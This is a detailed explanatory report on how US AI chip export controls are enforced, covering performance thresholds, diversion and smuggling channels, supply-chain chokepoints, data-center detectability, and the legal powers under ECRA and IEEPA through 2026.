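# Enforcing AI chip export controls through bilateral agreements and emergency measures

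## What do AI chip export controls restrict, and why does enforcement need other states?

AI chip export controls bar companies from sending the processors behind modern AI models to certain countries or buyers, or for certain uses, without a government license. The United States introduced the first of its current controls in October 2022, with China as the main target. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. It justifies the controls by arguing that AI models trained on advanced chips can help China improve weapons and surveillance systems (BIS, 2023).

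AI chip export controls are harder to enforce than to write. Factories in Taiwan make most of the chips, and many of the data centers that buy them are in Southeast Asia, the Gulf or Europe. A government therefore has to enforce its restrictions in those places, even years after the sale. It can try to do so through agreements with other governments or quick executive action, or it can wait for its legislature to pass a more comprehensive law.

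### The chip and the threshold

An AI chip is a processor built to multiply large tables of numbers very fast, which is most of the work in training and running an AI model. The usual example is Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Data centers usually buy these chips already installed in servers. A server maker mounts several of them, commonly eight, in a case with ordinary processors, memory and cooling, and the data center operator racks the servers and wires them together. Entry 3A090 of the US control list covers the chip itself, and entry 4A090 covers computers and assemblies that contain it.

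The list does not name products. It sets a level of performance, which BIS calls total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so the datasheet figure is normally already 2 × MacTOPS and needs no further doubling. The bit length is that of the largest input to the multiplication. The exporter adds up the values for all processing units on a chip and, if the chip works at several bit lengths, uses the highest result.

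Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying that by the bit length, 8, gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800. The result is the same at 16 bits, where the chip does half as many operations per second. Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high for data in which the chip can skip many zeros, but the rule counts only the ordinary "dense" rate. The H100's TPP is more than three times the October 2023 rule's main threshold of 4,800. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays a similar estimate, that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, or 16,000 each.

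Designers can get around a threshold on single chips by selling several weaker ones instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore also controls chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if they have at least 5.92 TPP per square millimeter of the relevant silicon. It applies lighter controls to a band of less dense data center chips.

### Which movements need a license

A license is the government's permission for a particular transaction. Whether a shipment needs one depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. License exceptions let some shipments go without an individual license if the exporter meets set conditions. BIS decides license applications under a published policy, which may be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or a case-by-case review.

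US chip export controls cover more than shipments from the United States. If a supplier sends a server from California to a buyer in Singapore, that is an export. If the buyer resells it to a firm in Malaysia, that is a re-export, which the US also claims authority to regulate. If the Malaysian firm then hands the server to another local company or puts it to a different use, that is an in-country transfer, which need not pass through customs. The foreign direct product rule extends the controls to a server shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to Malaysia. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* describes this rule as jurisdiction over foreign goods that derive from US technology, software or equipment.

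The end user is whoever ultimately receives and uses the item. Diversion occurs when a controlled item reaches a place, user or use that its export was not authorized for. It can involve smuggling, with false papers and relabeled crates. It can also happen without the server being moved, if an unauthorized customer starts using it.

Two further rules depend on who the buyer is. Suppliers need a license to send controlled goods to foreign organizations on the Entity List. Until 2025 the list covered only the organizations it named, so the restrictions did not apply to a new subsidiary with a new name. BIS tried to close that gap in September 2025 by extending the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed ones. It then suspended the change after trade talks with China, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025).

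The other rule requires a license to send advanced chips anywhere outside the United States if the recipient or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this requirement stayed in force while BIS left other parts of its worldwide system unenforced. An exporter selling to a data center in Jakarta therefore has to know who owns it, and an official who later checks the sale has to confirm the ownership from records in Jakarta.

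### The US rules from 2022 to 2026

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the US controls as expanding since 2022, though "in fits and starts". The main steps were these:

- October 2022: the first controls on advanced chips, and on computers containing them, for China.
- October 2023: new performance thresholds and a longer list of countries.
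- December 2024: more foreign direct product rules, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).
- January 2025: the AI Diffusion Rule, in which the Bureau of Industry and Security extended licensing worldwide, and checks for chip factories and packagers, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).
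- May 2025: the decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, with guidance on preventing diversion, both covered in Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.
- September 2025: the extension of the Entity List to majority-owned affiliates.
- November 2025: a one-year stay of that extension, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025).
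- January 2026: case-by-case review, in place of presumed denial, for chips of the class of Nvidia's H200 going to China, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).
- May 2026: guidance confirming the headquarters rule.
- November 2026: a rule on chips rented over a network, with license requirements for five more countries and the formal end of most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

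In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in correspondence, reports and other non-statutory documents. The order, which Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints in full, does not change earlier regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) uses "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers" for what were previously called AI chips and servers. Some other agencies still wrote "AI" in early December, according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

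### Why one state cannot enforce the rules alone

A state can pass laws about what people do abroad, but its officials cannot enforce them there without the host government's consent. A US agent in Kuala Lumpur, for example, has no power without that consent to search a warehouse, seize a server, arrest a director or make a bank hand over its records. In a diversion case, the agent needs the same consent to get at nearly all the evidence, including the purchase orders, the import declarations, the racks where chips with the matching serial numbers should be, and the people who signed for the delivery.

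The standard tool is the end-use check, a visit or inquiry to confirm that the item is where the exporter declared it would be and is being used as declared. It works only if the local government allows it, and China's control over such visits was already a point of dispute in 2022. Along with the first chip rules, BIS announced that if a foreign government prevents a check, it will automatically consider adding the company to the Entity List or to the Unverified List, a less severe list for firms it has been unable to check, as Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Industries* (2022) reports. This gives the company a reason to lobby its own government for access, but it does not itself locate any chips.

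BIS can also make sellers do some of the checking. Under the latest rule, an exporter must obtain and keep records of how a foreign data center checks its customers, and must treat missing answers as a warning sign to resolve before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The seller has leverage before the sale because the data center wants the chips and the seller can refuse to supply them. Afterwards, the seller has only its contract and whatever the data center chooses to tell it. The rule also places duties directly on data center operators outside the United States, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), but those duties don't give US officials the right to enter the data centers.

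License conditions are also hard to enforce abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* concludes that the requirements in licenses for H200 sales to China are hard to audit and enforce once the chips are in the country. China is the extreme case because its government does not want to help, but even a friendly government may have too few inspectors or no law of its own that makes re-exporting the chips a crime.

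Diversion also shifts to new countries. In the year after the first rules, BIS saw Chinese entities get restricted goods through third countries, so in October 2023 it required licenses for more destinations. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) lists Vietnam, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia among them. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil followed in November 2026. For each added destination, BIS can review a sale before it happens, but if the buyer has lied, BIS will need that country's customs service, company register and courts.

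The controls also need the support of other supplier states, because a buyer who can get an equivalent chip, or the machines to make one, from another country has no need to smuggle. The October 2022 controls were unilateral, and Mondaq judged at the time that their long-term effect would depend heavily on whether the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan adopted similar ones.

The United States can still prosecute companies and people within its reach, and it can cut a foreign firm off from future supplies. The threat of a cutoff probably does more than any inspector could to deter a large cloud company that expects to buy the next three generations of Nvidia chips. It does very little to deter a shell company that its owners plan to abandon after one purchase.

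### Legislation, agreements and executive measures

A government that finds its enforcement too weak can change the law, make a deal with another state, or use the executive powers it already has.

Legislation can do things that the executive cannot do alone, such as creating new offenses, raising penalties, paying for more inspectors or clarifying how far an agency's authority extends, but it is slow. In January 2026 Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act, to make clear that export control law covers some uses of chips over a network. WilmerHale notes that BIS had pressed for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. BIS issued a rule on the subject in November, although the bill was still not law.

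In an agreement between states, the partner promises to act on its own territory, for example by admitting inspectors, sharing customs data, licensing re-exports, or prosecuting offenders. Only this route directly addresses the exporting state's lack of police powers abroad, because the partner has those powers there. But enforcement depends on the partner's domestic law and continued interest, and a government that earns money from data centers or transit trade may be less willing to enforce the agreement than it promised.

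Executive measures are the fast route, but only some are emergency measures, though people often use that label for all of them. Strictly, an emergency measure rests on a declared emergency or on a power reserved for urgent cases. The main US example is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), under which the president must first declare a national emergency. The chip controls have mostly not needed IEEPA. They rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), a permanent statute that the government can use without declaring an emergency.

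The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) act quickly enough without a declaration of emergency. BIS announced the first chip controls on October 7, 2022. Some took effect that day and most of the others within two weeks. When companies complained that they should have been consulted first, BIS replied that ECRA allows it to impose controls without first proposing them, and that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. BIS usually issues interim final rules, which take effect first and are open to comment afterwards. The November 2026 rule, which also relies on ECRA, came into force four days after BIS released it, with comments open until January 2027. The wording of the statute limits what such rules can do.

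Executive measures can also help secure agreements. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or Entity List designations. The Vanguard USA also reports that Malaysia's trade minister announced in November 2026 that data centers in his country would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. An American exporter can ask a Malaysian customer for those figures, but only Malaysia can compel every data center in the country to provide them.

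## Which features of chips make enforcement easier or harder?

AI chips are easiest to control before they leave the factory, because a handful of companies make nearly all of them. After that, thousands of firms assemble, resell, rent out and use the chips, and nobody has records of the whole trade.

### A few companies make the chips

Nvidia designs its chips but, like Google, Amazon and AMD, has Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) etch the circuits onto silicon wafers. Nearly all the world's AI chips pass through TSMC, mostly in Taiwan, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI and its hardware.

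TSMC also does the advanced packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive kind. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and America's Micron make most of that memory. Chip factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest circuits, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them.

An agreement on new supply therefore needs few partners. If Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands cooperate with the United States, a buyer elsewhere has almost no other source of equivalent new chips. Executive measures also work well at this stage. TSMC cannot hide its factories and depends on US technology, so it has strong reasons to obey the foreign direct product rule. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) argue in *How to Catch a GPU* that authorities could track every new AI chip from fabrication to installation, and could halt production if tracking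 failed. They assess only technical feasibility, and Taiwan would be reluctant to agree to a halt.

Chipmaking machines are even easier to control than chips. One ASML lithography machine at an Intel plant weighs 165 tons, whereas a traveler can carry an AI chip in a bag.

A government does not necessarily control the part of the supply chain on its territory. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between the country where a company is headquartered and the country where the work takes place. Vietnam, for example, hosts four of the supply-chain positions recorded in the report, including chip assembly and testing, but Vietnamese companies account for only one. An agreement with such a country may require it to police a foreign company's plant, and that company's home government may object.

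Chip scarcity strengthens the controlling states' position for now. Chip production now limits the growth of AI computing, and new capacity takes years to build, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). A seller denied a license can probably sell the same chips to someone else, so it loses less than it would if chips were plentiful. But scarcity also raises the price that unlicensed buyers will pay, which makes diversion more profitable.

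China's own chip production lies outside this system. US controls cut Huawei off from TSMC, and Huawei now gets its Ascend chips, which made up about 6 percent of AI chips in 2025, through a separate manufacturing chain. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory can slow that chain's growth, but rules on Nvidia's customers do not affect it.

### Where the records end

A chip may pass through four or five companies after TSMC packages it and before it is used. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe the main channels. Some data centers buy directly from the chip designer. Others buy from server builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo, or from resellers, which get their stock from distributors. There are only a few large distributors, but many small resellers worldwide.

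Suppose a data center in Malaysia buys servers from a local reseller. Nvidia knows which server builder received the chips, and the builder knows which distributor received the servers. The distributor has an invoice to the reseller, but only the reseller has the invoice to the data center. If the servers left the United States, the exporter had to file the shipment's details electronically beforehand. The Bureau of Industry and Security can see that filing, but later sales inside Malaysia do not update it.

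US recordkeeping rules do not generally require data centers to keep inventory logs. The exception is a program for pre-approved foreign data centers, which must keep logs and report twice a year. For most other sites, the Bureau of Industry and Security has the quantities on license applications and export filings. These show what exporters have shipped over the years, which may differ from what the sites hold today.

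Liability weakens along the same chain. Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what a reseller does with the chips unless they know that it intends to divert them. They must ask questions when they see warning signs, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out. The reseller is liable under US law even if it is foreign. US officials can fine it without anyone's permission, but they generally need its government's help to inspect its records. Avellar and Grunewald therefore think document checks are mainly useful for confirming that US companies and their foreign subsidiaries do not sell directly to prohibited customers. They rate such checks as weak against a skilled smuggler, who can forge the documents.

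Chips may also take weeks or months to enter service after they are sold, and a location check that relies on a chip's replies over a network cannot find a chip that nobody has plugged in. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset on who holds the world's AI computing power, relies largely on revenue that chip designers book when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. Epoch AI estimates that companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running, assuming a delay of one quarter. The other 4 million or so were in factories, warehouses, trucks or half-built data centers.

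### Billing and delivery

Sales figures can be misleading about where chips go. In the quarter to October 2024, Nvidia attributed about 22 percent of its revenue to Singapore, but Singapore's government said in February 2025 that only about 1 percent came from products physically delivered there. The figures differ because Nvidia sorted its sales by billing address, and many multinational companies buy for a whole region through a Singapore office. Such an office can order servers that ship directly from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia or the United States.

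The gap between the two percentages is therefore not evidence of smuggling, but it affects what an agreement with Singapore could achieve. Customs inspections there would cover only the small share of chips that physically arrive. Singapore can also compel local firms to hand over company records, contracts and bank payment records, which would cover a far larger share of Nvidia's sales.

Customs records are a better guide to delivery. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, which summarizes its work on import data, reports that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China made itself. But customs records depend on what traders declare, and two countries' records of the same trade may not match. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8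 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such a mismatch is visible in published statistics, but to learn which companies were behind it, investigators need the individual declarations held by the two customs services.

### Price, weight and size

AI chips are very valuable for their weight. The H100 cost about $34,000 at launch, according to Epoch AI, which also cites August 2024 reports that Google had ordered 400,000 of the newer GB200s for about $15 billion, or $37,500 each. The table combines these prices with the approximate weights, sizes and power ratings that Nvidia publishes. It counts only the AI chips' value, so complete servers and racks are worth somewhat more than it shows.

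| Form | AI chips | Value of the chips | Weight | Value per kilogram | Size | Maximum power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 card | 1 | $34,000 | 1.2 kg | $28,000 | 27 × 11 cm, about 4 cm thick | 0.35 kW |
| DGX H100 server | 8 | $272,000 | 130 kg | $2,100 | 90 × 48 × 36 cm | 10 kW |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 72 | $2.7 million | 1,360 kg | $2,000 | 2.2 m tall, 0.6 m wide | 120 kW |

A single card is worth more than ten times as much per kilogram as a server, because a server is mostly metal, fans, power supplies and cooling parts. Even so, shipping costs do little to deter people from sending servers by a roundabout route. At $10 a kilogram, air freight for the eight-chip server would cost $1,300, or about half a percent of the value of its chips.

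Weight matters more for large quantities. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs 1,250 servers, which together weigh over 160 tons, more than one large freighter aircraft can carry. Developers of the most advanced AI models use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Moving that many illegally takes repeated purchases, many shipments and a lot of warehouse space, which means more people who might talk and more documents that might not match. A small cluster needs far less of all this. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* converts the threshold in the November 2026 rule on rented chips to roughly 760 H100s, which would take 95 servers weighing about 12 tons.

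Newer hardware has more computing power per ton. Nvidia rates each GB200 chip at about 5,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations per second, which gives a total processing performance of 40,000. Five racks of these chips weigh less than 7 tons and exceed the rule's threshold of 12 million. But a complete rack is awkward to move and needs liquid cooling, so it is harder to resell discreetly than a few servers.

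### Power and cooling

An AI chip at full load draws about 1,000 watts. Cooling and other equipment bring a data center's total draw to roughly twice that of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Large sites therefore need big grid connections and leave traces that a government can look for.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how much harder those traces are to detect at smaller sites. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts by their estimate and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on such a small building and are visible from space. A site with 1,000 can use air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels. One with 100 fits in a 12-meter container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. Electricity records are also less useful for finding small sites. They cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide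 above 10 megawatts, against 10,000 to 30,000 above a tenth of a megawatt. A data center drawing a tenth of a megawatt also uses no more electricity than many ordinary businesses.

A state can look for large sites by satellite without anyone's agreement. To find smaller ones, it needs electricity records, building permits or local inspectors, which depend on the host government. A cluster at the threshold of the November 2026 rule would draw only about 1 megawatt, making it far too small for satellites to find reliably. More efficient chips make detection harder because the same computing power fits into a smaller site. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100, from 2020.

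### Software and repair

Chips also depend somewhat on their maker after the sale. An Nvidia chip needs Nvidia's drivers and other software to run, and a large operator wants updates, spare parts and technicians. The US government can order a US company to withhold this software and support from a particular customer, without a new agreement or law. But a chip with working software does not normally need Nvidia's permission to keep running. Independent workshops can also do repairs, and Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were fixing banned Nvidia chips.

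Withdrawing support probably hurts unauthorized buyers most when they use rack-scale systems, which are harder to install and keep running. Overheating in early GB200 racks led even some of the largest cloud companies to delay or cancel orders, and an unauthorized buyer with the same problem could not get Nvidia's help.

### Useful life and resale

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips typically last three to six years. They become outdated for frontier models somewhat earlier. For leading chips since Nvidia's V100, the median time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. For all notable AI models, it was closer to two years.

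Older chips lose value because newer ones do more for the same money. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia's GB300 offered about 2.3 times as much computing power per dollar as the H100 and H200, according to Epoch AI. The gap per chip is wider for running AI agents, which keep long texts in memory. Epoch AI's model gives the GB300 eight times the H200's capacity for this work, according to the Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), although one test with a real model reached only about half the calculated figure for the GB300. Total processing performance leaves out memory, so a limit based on it understates how much more useful the newest chips are for running agents.

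This aging helps enforcement, because it gives the threat of a cutoff its force and makes a smuggled chip less useful every year.

Resale makes enforcement harder. The H100s that companies bought in 2023 and 2024 will reach the end of their typical lives between 2026 and 2030, and many owners will want to sell them. The controls still cover used H100s, but the seller may be a bankrupt data center or a broker who has never dealt with Nvidia, and the shipment may not pass through a US port. Officials can monitor a few large distributors of new chips much more easily than a secondhand market. A bilateral agreement could help by having the partner state register large installations and require owners to report sales.

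### Stock and flow

Export controls restrict new shipments of chips. Even if they block every new shipment, a rival's existing data centers can keep using the chips they already have until those chips break or their owners replace them.

The flow matters a great deal, however, because it is growing so fast. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024. If additions grow by a factor *g* each year, the last *n* years account for this share of everything ever sold:

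share = 1 − 1/*g*ⁿ

When *g* is 2.5, the last year accounts for 60 percent and the last two years for 84 percent. A government that lets enforcement slip for two years could therefore let through more computing power than it stopped in all previous years.

The same growth makes an old stock a smaller share of the world's total, which grew about 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026. At that rate, a country that held 10 percent of the total and received nothing new would hold 3.8 percent after one year and 1.5 percent after two. It could still do everything with its chips that it could do before, including running capable models or supporting weapons research. Controls on new shipments can thus put a country further behind within a year or two, but they take much longer to reduce what it can do in absolute terms.

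Even without a host government's help, the United States can use future chip supplies as leverage over chips already abroad. Under the November 2026 rule, data centers that already rent chips to Chinese companies must get licenses within 90 days or face limits on future supplies, as ChinaTalk explains.

### Who owns the chips

The five largest chip designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. Because the chips differ so much in speed, Epoch AI also converts them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. That total is also about 20 million.

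Koopmanschap and Barten break down Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million by owner. They call these units chips, but the numbers match Epoch AI's totals in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to named companies, attributed 1.12 million to Chinese owners as a group, and assigned 3.36 million to other owners, some small known firms and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the remainder too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for.

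On April 15, 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected a double count that had inflated its total by about a million, and on April 30 it added an estimate of Nvidia chips smuggled into China. The figure of 1.12 million for China appears to exclude the smuggled chips, because Epoch AI describes them as about a third of China's computing power, and its central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents would be well over half of 1.12 million. If the smuggled chips had been in the "other" group, the newest version would put China at around 1.8 million and the other owners at around 2.7 million.

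A few firms own much of the traced total. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. All five have their headquarters in the United States, so US officials can demand records from them or fine them without a foreign government's help. The November 2026 rule reflects this by exempting shipments to US-headquartered buyers in the five newly added countries from the license requirement if the exporter reports the shipments monthly. Agreements with other countries matter most for the remaining 29 percent, or nearly 6 million H100-equivalents.

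Epoch AI's dataset records who owns the chips, but not where they are or who uses them. If an AI developer rents chips from a cloud company, Epoch AI counts them as the cloud company's. OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the computing power they used at the end of 2025, so the dataset doesn't show most of their use. It also wouldn't show a Chinese developer's use of chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count all the computing power available to China, including smuggled and rented chips. Two separate methods both gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but the paper expresses confidence in that number only to within an order of magnitude. It attributes the uncertainty to the lack of records on smuggling and remote access, and calls for requiring cloud companies to identify their customers.

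## Which powers let the US government act without new legislation?

The US government can restrict chip exports under two main statutes. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is for emergencies, and presidents used it to keep the whole export control system running for most of the years between 1983 and 2018. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), a permanent statute, is now the legal basis for the chip controls and gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) most of its tools for acting quickly.

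### How a declared emergency works

To use IEEPA, the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat", largely from abroad, to US national security, foreign policy or the economy. He must then declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which sets common procedures for more than a hundred emergency powers. After that, he can investigate, regulate or prohibit many dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has any interest. The statute expressly covers exports and lets the president act through licenses, so he could use an emergency declaration to set up a complete export licensing system.

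The foreign-interest condition excludes very little. Casey, Rennack and Elsea (2024) point out in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* that few large transactions today lack some foreign interest. A California company's sale of a server to a foreign-owned data center would easily qualify.

The president must report to Congress when he invokes these powers, and periodically afterwards. The emergency ends on its anniversary unless he renews it by publishing a notice and notifying Congress, but he can renew it any number of times.

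Congress could originally end an emergency by a vote of both houses, without the president's agreement. In 1983 the Supreme Court held, in a case about a different law, that such legislative vetoes are unconstitutional. Congress then changed the procedure to a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so it now needs a two-thirds majority in each house to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. By January 2024 presidents had declared 69 emergencies under IEEPA, by Casey and colleagues' count, of which 39 were still in force and none had been ended by Congress.

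### Export controls under emergency powers

US export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, including chips, used to be based on the Export Administration Act of 1979. Congress gave the Act an expiry date to force itself to review the controls periodically, but repeatedly failed to renew it in time. Presidents had used the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 to keep controls in force during at least four similar lapses in the 1970s, and Congress took much of the wording of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) from that law.

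When the 1979 Act expired in October 1983, President Ronald Reagan declared an emergency under IEEPA and ordered the existing regulations to continue. Congress revived the Act that December but let it expire again in March 1984. House and Senate negotiators settled most of their differences that year, then deadlocked over the Defense Department's role in reviewing licenses and over sanctions on South Africa. This second gap lasted until the summer of 1985. The longest gap began in August 2001, when President George W. Bush declared a new emergency. He and his successors renewed it every year, so for 17 years the system's legal basis depended on an annual notice.

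Two practicing lawyers, Harris and Bialos (1985), argued in *The Strange New World of United States Export Controls* that lapses in the Export Administration Act freed the president from the limits Congress had written into it. They accepted that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covered export controls, because its text refers to exports and a House committee had foreseen this use in a 1977 report. But they doubted that a lapse was a real emergency, because leaks of US technology were the ordinary, recurring problem that had led Congress to pass export control laws, and Congress itself had caused the lapse. They nevertheless expected courts to leave that judgment to the president.

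Harris and Bialos's main point was that the president could redesign the whole export control system during a lapse in the 1979 Act. The Act contained detailed requirements for how the Commerce Department should control exports, but IEEPA has no equivalent requirements and does not oblige the president to keep the old regulations. They concluded that he could even veto a bill to revive the Act and carry on under emergency powers. They acknowledged that presidents had in practice kept the existing policies, but they wanted Congress to amend IEEPA to forbid major changes during a lapse.

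The president gained freedom over policy but lost some power to punish violations. At the time, the maximum civil fine for breaking a national security control was $100,000 under the regulations but only $10,000 under IEEPA, and Harris and Bialos considered the higher fines invalid during a lapse in the Act. In 2005 a district court held that the conspiracy provisions in the regulations had lapsed with the Act. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the president could not use IEEPA to give the court jurisdiction over a company's appeal. Casey and colleagues conclude that such cases seem to depend on whether IEEPA itself authorizes the disputed action.

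### What the Export Control Reform Act changed

Congress passed ECRA in August 2018 without an expiry date. That same month, President Donald Trump renewed the 2001 emergency, again on the ground that Congress had not renewed the 1979 Act (Visual Compliance, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations*, 2018). By 2021, the official reason was that three surviving sections of the 1979 Act still depended on IEEPA, according to the notice in Visual Compliance's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations* (2021). Those sections provide for sanctions over missile proliferation, chemical and biological weapons, and violations of multilateral export controls.

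The emergency was still in force in August 2026, when the president sent Congress another renewal (House of Representatives, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Export Control Regulations*, 2026). If he let it end, those three sets of sanctions would lose their legal basis, but the chip controls would not.

ECRA authorizes the president to control exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items under US jurisdiction, "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons", in the words of the U.S. Code's *Authority of the President*. The powers listed in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* include attaching conditions to licenses, revoking them, demanding information, and searching or seizing shipments. ECRA also leaves other export control laws intact, so the president can still use IEEPA.

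An emergency order under IEEPA could do some things that ECRA cannot. ECRA mainly regulates the movement of items. It covers Americans' other activities only if they relate to specific subjects, such as missiles, chemical weapons or foreign military and intelligence services. IEEPA also covers money and property, so a president could use it to freeze a smuggling network's US bank accounts or forbid Americans to finance its purchases.

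The president might not need to declare a new emergency. Former President Joe Biden declared one in August 2023 over the progress of "countries of concern" in sensitive military, intelligence and surveillance technologies, and used it to restrict US investment in Chinese chip and AI companies. The president extended it in August 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries* (2026).

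However, companies can challenge emergency measures in court more easily than measures under ECRA. The Administrative Procedure Act normally makes federal agencies invite comments before they issue a rule, and lets courts overturn arbitrary decisions. Congress exempted most export control decisions from both provisions in the 1979 Act. In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, recommended repealing that exemption, but Congress kept it in ECRA. IEEPA contains no such exemption, so during the 1984 gap a federal court agreed to review the Commerce Department's refusal to let a company export lead glass windows to India. Harris and Bialos still expected few such challenges to succeed.

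The TikTok and WeChat cases show that legal challenges to measures under IEEPA can succeed. In 2020 the Commerce Department used IEEPA to ban transactions that kept the two Chinese apps running in the United States, and courts in three cases issued preliminary injunctions. Two of the injunctions relied on IEEPA's exemptions for personal communications and informational materials, such as films and photographs, and the third relied on freedom of speech. Congress wrote IEEPA's exemptions into ECRA too. They hardly affect controls on servers, but a company might invoke them against controls on software or data.

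### The 2026 tariff ruling

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. Trump had relied on the statute's power to "regulate" importation to impose tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The majority reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that the Constitution gives the taxing power to Congress, and that none of the nine verbs in IEEPA's list of powers refers to raising revenue.

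An export ban does not have this problem. IEEPA expressly lets the president "prevent or prohibit" exports, and the majority treated blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as normal uses of the Act. The ruling therefore gives little reason to doubt that he could use IEEPA to ban chip exports or require licenses for them. The ruling also does not affect ECRA, so the existing chip controls do not depend on how courts read IEEPA.

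The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Supreme Court majority used that ban as an argument against the IEEPA tariffs. IEEPA applies the verb "regulate" to both imports and exports, so if "regulate" included taxing, part of the statute would be unconstitutional. ECRA separately bars fees for export license applications.

The Court did not define the limits of the power to regulate imports or decide whether judges can review an emergency declaration. Three of the six justices in the majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorization from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political importance. They rejected an exception for emergencies. The other three thought the doctrine unnecessary in this case, so that part of the opinion lacked a majority. A plain export ban would probably satisfy the doctrine. A more unusual order,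 such as one compelling chip owners worldwide to install tracking equipment, would be easier to challenge.

The ruling also weakens Harris and Bialos's premise that courts would read IEEPA broadly. They cited a 1981 Supreme Court decision on Iranian assets and a 1975 decision that upheld President Richard Nixon's import surcharge. The 2026 majority called the first "exceedingly narrow" and declined to treat the second as settled law.

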